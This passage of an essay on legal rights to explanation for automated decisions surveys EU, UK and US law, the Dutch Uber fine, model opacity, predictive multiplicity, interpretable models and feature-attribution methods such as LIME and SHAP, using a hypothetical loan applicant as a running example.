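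Many systems may remain exempt even after the new date. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the AI Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore keep using an old screening program for years without owing rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but the postponement makes that a distant prospect.

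The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. It does not mention an explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account when they interpret similar wording elsewhere in UK law.

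The American approach is older and simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Ana's notice would have to name her missed payment and her debt. That would alert her to the clerk's mistake, which the European explanation might not do.

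The notice can still contain very little detail. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Ana would not learn that a debt of 10 would have been low enough. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for consumer lending rules, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The circular only interprets the Act and the regulation, which are the source of this duty.

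In 2024, Colorado's legislature extended the idea beyond credit with an AI law. As first passed, the law required organisations to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance, and to let them correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far was mostly about human review. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts with persistently low ratings. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The case covered events between 2018 and 2022 and began with a French human rights group's complaint on behalf of more than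 170 drivers.

*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes Uber's breach of Article 22 of the GDPR to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adds that Uber breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about automated decision-making. Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Neither finding was that Uber had refused to explain a particular deactivation to the driver who asked about it.

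Uber has appealed, so the fine is not final. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson told Reuters the company strongly disagreed and that its policies included human reviews. The EDPB reports that the violations have stopped. An earlier Dutch fine in the same dispute, for failing to inform drivers properly, was €10 million. The two cases are not directly comparable, but the difference in fines would probably make a company worry more about having a person review its decisions than about how well it explains them.

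### Can a company comply without explaining anything?

Górski argues that rights to explanation risk becoming a "regulatory fiction", in which companies meet the formal requirement but consumers learn nothing they can use. Most technical explanation methods were built to help developers find faults in a model. When researchers showed lawyers text in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a classification, the lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure how to interpret it. Górski adds that global explanations, such as a model's overall weights, can often mislead an individual applicant.

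Górski wants decision-makers to give a justification in addition to the technical account, drawing on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, whatever led to the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet a similar standard by giving the applicant the facts, the legal and contractual provisions, and an argument the applicant could dispute.

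Unlike a list of factors, this would tell Ana the lender's reason for the extra 10-point penalty. It resembles the account of reasons that Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe. It also has the weakness of normative explanations. A lender could offer it without revealing how the model reached the decision, so a justification is valuable only alongside a faithful explanation. Górski suggests that language models might eventually draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their errors. That seems likely to make the problem worse unless someone checks the draft against what the scoring model did.

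The Dun & Bradstreet judgment answers part of the criticism. Górski's paper discusses SCHUFA and earlier national cases but not this one, and its objection to giving consumers formulas and weights is close to what the Court held in paragraph 59. The Court also gave companies a practical option, which is to rerun the model with one input changed, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed, and report the result in a sentence. National courts and regulators now have a standard to apply, which they lacked when Wachter and colleagues wrote.

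This standard is workable for an honest company but less effective against a careless or dishonest one. The CJEU did not specify which changes a company has to report, so a lender could choose those that expose it least. An applicant also has no easy way to tell whether the explanation is true. CK received an account of her credit standing that conflicted with the profile used to refuse her, and the council responsible for enforcement accepted that account. More than five years after she won a final order for meaningful information, the CJEU sent her case back to Vienna for a court to decide what the agency had to tell her.

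## Why publishing the data, code and model may not explain a decision

A lender could publish the code for its scoring system, the past cases it trained the model on, and the model itself with all its weights. The CJEU held that a bare formula would not explain a decision, largely because a layperson could learn so little from one. Experts also run into difficulties, which depend on which part the lender publishes.

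### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), separated three reasons why people can't follow an algorithm. The owner may keep it secret, the person may lack the technical skill to read it, or the model may combine so many inputs, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that skill doesn't help much. Ana's lender can solve the problem of secrecy by publishing its formula. If it publishes the formula as a computer program, Ana may need a friend who can code to read it. But if the program contains a million interacting weights, her friend can't follow it either.

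*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) instead distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know how a system reached its result and whether they could find out. Under "shallow" opacity, the applicant doesn't know, but the bank could find out. Under "standard" opacity, the bank's own experts don't know either. Under "deep" opacity, the experts couldn't find out no matter what they tried. When a bank employee says "the system has decided", Ana can't tell which kind of opacity she faces. Publication mainly helps with shallow opacity, where somebody already has the answer and is choosing not to share it.

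*On the opacity of deep neural networks* distinguishes the opacity of inference from the opacity of training. Roughly, someone may not know why a finished network turns a given input into a given output, or why training produced that network. The weights are relevant to the first question, and the code and data to the second.

### What the code leaves out

Because a machine-learning model gets its rule from past cases, a lender and a hospital could run the same training code and end up with very different models. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the code shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data.

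They also doubt that reading code works very well for ordinary software. Their example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in open-source code that anyone could read, yet it got through review and nobody noticed it for two years. Commercial tools designed to catch exactly that class of error missed it as well. Code can also behave differently depending on things outside it, such as the version of another program it relies on or the time of day. Running the program helps with this, but only for the inputs somebody tries. (There are also theorems about what no procedure can establish from code, though they matter more for prediction.)

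An applicant has a further worry, which is whether the lender used the published code at all. Reading it more carefully won't settle that.

### Why the data does not settle the model

Training data is often too private to publish. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2018) suggests publishing statistical summaries instead, or artificial data with similar properties. The paper treats this as essential because code means little without the data it ran on, and because much bias enters earlier, when someone cleans and filters the records.

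Even if the lender publishes every record, the data alone doesn't determine which model the lender gets. Developers choose what type of rule the algorithm may search for and which mistakes count as worse than others. Many methods also start from random weights or train on random samples, so running the same code twice on the same data can give two different models.

Imagine that a second team at Ana's lender trains its own model on the same past loans and gets:

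S = 40 + I − D − 8M

This model has no extra penalty for debt and subtracts 8 points for a missed payment instead of 10. Ana scores 40 + 30 − 12 − 8 = 50, so it approves her. Suppose the two models are equally accurate on the lender's test set. They agree about everyone who has never missed a payment, since the formulas are then identical, but they disagree about some of the people who have. If they disagree about 40 people in the test set, each model must be right about 20 of them. The test results don't favour either formula, but Ana gets a loan under only one of them.

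Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it can affect a large share of people. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about up to 20% of them. Models can disagree more when outcomes are harder to predict. If each is wrong about a third of applicants, they can disagree about up to two-thirds.

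In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how often models with similar accuracy make conflicting predictions. They used records ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for more than 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one. These were simple linear models, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks.

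With neural networks, even the random starting point can matter. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that medical-imaging models differing only in their random seed did about equally well on the usual test, but their results diverged on harder tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

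Ana's explanation is still true. The first model refused her because she had both a missed payment and a debt above 10. But the data, code and weights don't explain why the lender used that model rather than the other, because that depended on someone's choice or on the random seed.

Anna Meyer and colleagues surveyed laypeople for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025). Respondents thought multiplicity made the outcomes less fair, but not the procedure. They strongly opposed picking one good model and ignoring the rest, which is probably what most organisations do, and they also opposed choosing at random. A lender could instead send applicants to a loan officer when its good models disagree about them. It could also pick the good model that disadvantages protected groups least, as Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas proposed in *Model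 Multiplicity* (2022).

### Weights that nobody can follow

Anyone who has the finished model can reproduce every decision it makes, but whether they can understand those decisions depends on how the model's parts combine.

Suppose Ana's lender publishes its main weights: plus 1 for each thousand of income, minus 1 for each thousand of debt, and minus 10 for a missed payment. Ana would calculate that she had scored 48 and, because the weight on debt looks small, conclude that debt mattered little. The table below compares what she would expect with what the full formula gives.

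| Ana's debt | Score from the main weights | Actual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 38 | refuse |
| 11 | 49 | 39 | refuse |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | approve |
| 9 | 51 | 51 | approve |

Reducing her debt from 12 to 11 gains her one point, as the weights suggest, but reducing it from 11 to 10 gains her 11 points. Because she has missed a payment, a debt just above 10 loses her another 10 points, which no single weight for debt could show. The full formula at least includes this extra penalty as a term, whereas in most machine-learning models such effects arise from thousands of smaller steps.

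One example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police in northern England built with Cambridge University to help officers decide what to do with people they had arrested. It predicted whether a person would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or no offence in the next two years. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, the force used it on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021.

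Each part of HART is easy to understand. It is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and each tree applies a series of simple tests to details such as age and past offences. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes 509 trees that each cast one vote, and HART outputs the answer with the most votes. The trees use 34 features and were built from 104,000 custody records. Together they contain nearly 4.5 million decision points, almost 9,000 per tree.

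A person could trace one arrested man through all 509 trees and list the path he took through each. Many paths would reach the same vote by different routes, and some would reach the opposite vote. The list would be a complete account of the calculation, but he couldn't learn from it whether his age or his record had made the difference. When critics worried that HART used postcodes, its developers replied that the forecast involved so many conditional steps that no single feature could determine it. That may well be true, but the same complexity means that nobody can read off how much the postcode did matter.

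### What people do when they can see the model

All this suggests that a small, visible model should be much better for its users. Two sets of experiments have tested this, with mixed results.

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Each participant's model used either two features or eight, and was shown either with its weights visible or as a black box. The models made practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

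For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong. For example, the model valued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too highly, and participants who couldn't see the weights corrected for this more than those who could.

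The researchers suspected that information overload made people who were busy with the weights pay less attention to the strange apartment. A later experiment supported this, as the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared when the screen highlighted the unusual combination of rooms. Helping people spot errors is one of the main reasons for showing them a model, but on this evidence a loan officer who can see the formula might accept more of its mistakes.

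Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied trust. They built an "E-meter" that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words. It was only moderately accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In a first study, 12 students wrote about a recent emotional experience while thinking aloud. Some were baffled by the overall rating until they saw each word coloured by its score. But the student whose remark became the paper's title already had a theory of how the meter worked, and lost confidence in that theory after seeing the colours.

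The second study separated these effects. Forty-one people recruited online wrote at least 100 words each. One group saw only the overall dial, and the other also saw the coloured words. Those who saw only the dial judged it almost entirely by whether it agreed with them, with a correlation of −0.90 between disagreement and perceived accuracy. In the other group the correlation was −0.18, which is not distinguishable from zero in a group of 18. According to the fitted model, when the dial matched the writer's own view exactly, seeing the coloured words lowered its accuracy rating from about 7.0 to 5.6. When the dial was three points off on the survey's scale, seeing them raised the rating from about 1.8 to 3.5.

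The drop in confidence looks to me more like learning than harm, because the meter was crude. One participant who wrote "I was not thrilled" saw that it had counted "thrilled" as very positive. The increase is more worrying, because people whose writing the meter had badly misjudged had a higher opinion of it once they could see it working, even though its rating of them was no more accurate. An organisation could use this effect to calm angry applicants. The study was small and nothing depended on the rating, so the effect may differ for people who have been refused a loan.

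The two experiments show that being able to predict a model, catching its mistakes and trusting it are separate things, and that seeing the model's weights can improve one while worsening another. But neither experiment put participants in Ana's position. In the first, people used a model to make a decision, and in the second, they judged a tool that had no power over them.

### Models simple enough to read

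The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts most of these difficulties but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions…* (2019), Rudin argued that organisations should build models people can read, rather than publish a model nobody can follow or attach a separate explanation that may be wrong. A readable model serves as its own faithful explanation.

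Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Florida records behind ProPublica's investigation. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. That is the entire model, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also found, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions matched COMPAS, which was right about two times in three. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but the company responded that its recidivism score used only six of them. Outsiders could not have known this, which supports Rudin's case.

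Reading a model can also reveal mistakes that accuracy figures would not. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma *lowered* a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using this rule to decide who should go home could have killed people. The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same rule, and they decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

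Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each curve can take whatever shape fits the data, and a doctor can look at the curves one at a time. The asthma effect appeared again, but now the doctors could see it and remove it. The model was at least as accurate as a random forest on the same patients. A model of this kind would suit Ana's lender, because the extra penalty would show up as a single term for debt and missed payments. Publishing the hospital's data would not have exposed the error, because the asthma pattern was in the data and the model had learned it correctly.

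Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box from real home-equity loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, with accuracy close to that of the best black boxes. Predictive multiplicity is a reason to expect this. If a great many models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

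I find this convincing for credit and recidivism, where outcomes are noisy and a complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one. That is a reason to look for a simple model that is accurate enough, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Finding the best short rule list can take a lot of computation and expert time, and losing even one percentage point of accuracy means many more wrong decisions for a lender with millions of customers. A rule list that anyone can copy is also less profitable. Kroll and colleagues note in passing that choosing a system nobody can interpret over one that people can is a design decision, for which somebody can be held responsible.

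The approach has made less progress with images and language, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. *This Looks Like That* (Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others, 2019) describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or wing, with parts of training pictures. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than comparable ordinary networks. The comparisons are easy to read, but the network still computes the similarity internally. What it treats as similar may not look similar to a person, as Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues argued in their reply, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

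Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model with most of its weights forced to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The remaining connections were few and simple enough for the researchers to trace how the model did small tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in a line of code. Such networks need far more computing power to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability. The researchers said it remained a challenge to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is far fewer than leading chatbots have.

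Organisations are putting language models into work that people used to do in steps. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) argues that in administration the models replace steps that somebody could have inspected, and that organisations then redesign the process around the model. A benefits office that once had a checklist might have only a prompt and an answer. Rudin's advice would apply there, since a checklist is a readable model.

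Even a model that everyone can read may not show why its rule is justified. The CORELS list explicitly treats a man of 20 with no record as a likely offender. A judge can know exactly what the rule is and still reasonably ask whether a court should use it. Perhaps some decisions should not involve an algorithm at all. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*, took that view of decisions with the gravest effects on society and people's welfare, although two of them had worked on HART.

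### What disclosure does achieve

Disclosure is much more useful to people who study a system as a whole. For example, HART's developers published a list of features and detailed error tables. Scantamburlo and colleagues used the tables to show that a news report was wrong to say the tool's low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time. About 98% of the people it rated low-risk in a 2013 test set did not go on to commit a *serious* offence, but only 79% committed no offence, which is what "low risk" was supposed to mean.

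The same tables show an overall accuracy of 62.8% on the 2013 cases, down from 68.5% on the earlier ones. Random guessing in the right proportions would have scored 41%, and calling everybody moderate-risk would have scored 48%. Only about a third of the people HART rated high-risk committed a serious offence. This was partly deliberate, because senior officers had decided in advance that missing a dangerous person was worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one, and the developers weighted the errors to match. That decision affected thousands of people, and anyone could have debated it without examining the model's decision trees.

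The feature list also mattered. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2018 that one of the two postcode features came from Experian's Mosaic, a marketing product that sorts households into types such as "Disconnected Youth". But Scantamburlo and colleagues could not say whether HART treated men and women or other groups equally, because nobody had published how many people from each group were in the data. A few more rows in a table would have been enough to check this, without the 4.5 million decision points.

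Publication also allows replication. ProPublica released the data and code behind its COMPAS investigation, and the company and several academics reanalysed the same cases. They found that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, while ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high score. Both findings were correct, and mathematicians then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness. The outside researchers did this work without the model.

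Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, explain why individual applicants can't do this work. Most bias is unintended and shows up only across all of a system's users, not in the weights or in any one person's case. They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information looks like a remedy but few people have the time or skill to use it, much as few people read the privacy policies they agree to. *Transparent to whom* similarly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limitations of transparency, including that an organisation can hide what matters in a mass of disclosed material, that a system may have changed by the time anyone examines it, and that exposure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

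Full disclosure can also do harm. Tax cheats could learn what triggers an audit and avoid it, and publishing loan records would expose other people's finances. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a way to check a decision without publishing the rule. Before it sees any applications, the lender issues a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope with the formula inside. Later it gives Ana a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed formula gives her a score of 38 without revealing the formula. She would then know that the lender had used the same rule for her as for everyone else, and had not written it with her in mind. A proof like this could have helped CK, whose credit agency gave her an explanation that conflicted with its own profile of her.

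It would not tell Ana why she was refused, and Kroll and colleagues state that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. They also describe tools for limiting discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies that these tools can't guarantee a fair result, because bias often comes from society rather than from the code. Kim's reply is a reason to keep auditing outcomes even when the software provably does what its owner says.

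A small amount of relevant information can be more useful to someone who has been refused something than the full data, code and model. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation who was denied parole after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on the form, but the weights were secret, so he couldn't show the parole board whether it had made any difference. He didn't need to understand the whole model, because someone with access to it could have corrected the answer, run it again and told him the new score.

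## Explanations that score each input's contribution

Rodríguez needed only one rerun of the model, but several methods rerun a model thousands of times, with different changes to the inputs, and reduce the results to one number per input, called a feature attribution. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical report on a loan application in which a short time in work counted most against the applicant and an income of €75,000 counted most in favour. Attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision without changing the model. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need access to the model's internals.

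### LIME

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It imitates a complicated model with a simple one, but only near the case in question:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes random words, and for a photo it greys out random patches.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more.
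4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear formula with only a few terms. The coefficients in that formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the real model, the sum runs over the altered copies z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. The weight π(z) is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

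Someone has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose Ana's lender makes copies of her application that differ only in debt and, for simplicity, weights them equally. Copies with debts of 11, 12 and 13 thousand score 39, 38 and 37, so the fitted line loses 1 point per thousand of debt. Copies with debts from 8 to 16 thousand include some below the level where the extra penalty starts, and their line loses 2.5 points per thousand. Each line is the best straight-line fit to its copies, but neither shows the sudden drop in score between 10 and 11 thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is far from linear even close to the case, and they suggested measuring and reporting the fit. Explanations can also vary because the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook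 the resulting uncertainty.

LIME has worked well for finding faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist. The classifier was only 57% accurate on ordinary religious and atheist websites. Crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning then spent about 11 minutes marking words to remove, which produced a classifier that did much better on the websites.

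In another of their experiments, 27 graduate students judged a classifier that told wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. At first, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was easy to recognise, and the students only had to notice that the background mattered, whereas Ana needs more precision.

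### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. Shapley values are a way to share a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. The calculation starts from a baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's real values one at a time. It records how much the output moves when each input switches, and averages this over every possible order:

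φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The total number of inputs is n, and the number in S is |S|. The term v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch to their real values before i does.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

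- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, the input's score does not fall.

LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both, but Lundberg and Lee found different weights that make LIME produce Shapley values. The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't specify how to represent a "missing" input, a choice that matters a great deal.

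(The exact calculation needs the output for every set of inputs. Three inputs have 8 sets, and 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.)

### Ana's scores depend on the baseline

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and no missed payments, who scores 72. Ana scores 38, so there is a 34-point difference to divide among the inputs. Reducing income from 40 to 30 always lowers the score by 10 points, but because of the extra penalty, the effects of debt and the missed payment depend on which changes first.

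| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt changes first | −4 | −20 |
| Missed payment changes first | −14 | −10 |
| Average | −9 | −15 |

The extra 10-point loss is assigned to whichever input changes second, and averaging over the possible orders splits it equally between the two. Ana's Shapley values are therefore −10 for income, −9 for debt and −15 for the missed payment.

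Now keep the decision the same and change only the baseline applicant's debt.

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 8, no missed payment | 72 | −10 | −9 | −15 | −34 |
| Income 40, debt 12, no missed payment | 68 | −10 | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| Income 40, debt 20, no missed payment | 60 | −10 | +8 | −20 | −22 |

Every row is correct and satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties, but each compares Ana with someone different. The row with a baseline debt of 8 explains why she scored less than someone who earns more, owes less and has always paid on time. The row with a baseline debt of 12 explains why she scored less than someone who owes the same amount, so debt can't be part of the explanation. With a baseline debt of 20, her debt counts in her favour, although paying off 2 thousand of it would have got her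 the loan. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the same problem, in which an "arbitrary" choice of baseline makes an input appear to protect an applicant from rejection.

These are contrastive explanations in Lipton's sense, and the baseline is the foil. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately rather than leave it as a technical detail of the software. SHAP's usual baseline is an average over many people, so it explains why Ana scored 38 rather than the average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that there may be no possible case with the average output. Ana presumably wants to know why she didn't get a loan when others did, so approved applicants are a better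 comparison. A lender can also exploit the choice of baseline. If it picked one with a debt of 12, debt would drop off its list of reasons.

Contribution scores are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. If software fills in missing inputs independently of one another, it may test the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment. If it fills them in with values typical of people like the applicant, it can give a large score to an input the model never uses, such as a postcode, just because it indicates income. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends filling in inputs independently to explain the model, and using typical values to explain the wider system around it. Both kinds of result are called SHAP, so a reader has to find out which one the software computed.

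### Saliency maps and randomised networks

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how quickly the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and baseline values. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

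A saliency map can show a sharp picture of a bird while depending very little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by taking a network trained to recognise objects in photos and replacing its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely. The maps from simple gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for the randomised network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values stopped matching those in the original map almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, largely because the method multiplies by the image itself.

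The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a basic image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

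*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the check. This is a fair defence of the method, but people still can't judge a map by how convincing it looks.

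### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

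The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001 for pixels.

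Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory, was more recent, or gave an answer that matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

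Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is risky, because an explanation is most valuable when the model is doing something nobody expected. But two methods can give conflicting explanations without either being wrong. Ana's three sets of Shapley values differ on debt because each set measures something different. A data scientist with two conflicting charts may not know what each one measures.

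### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using attribution scores to predict the effect of changing an input can be no better than guessing. People often make such predictions. If income has a negative score, they assume that more income would help, and if an input scores zero, they assume that changing it would do nothing. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate curve for each input, each input gets the score it would get by itself.

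A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the baseline income is 40, and Ana earns 30. Model A gives 70 points at an income of 30 and rises steadily to 80 at 40. Model B also gives 70 at 30 and 80 at 40, but it falls slightly between 28 and 32 before climbing steeply. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 70 − 80 = −10 in both models. Earning a little more would help Ana under model A and hurt her under model B, so no rule can correctly infer from "−10" alone which of these would happen. In general, for any model, another model can behave identically near Ana's income but differ further away, so that the attribution equals any chosen number. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

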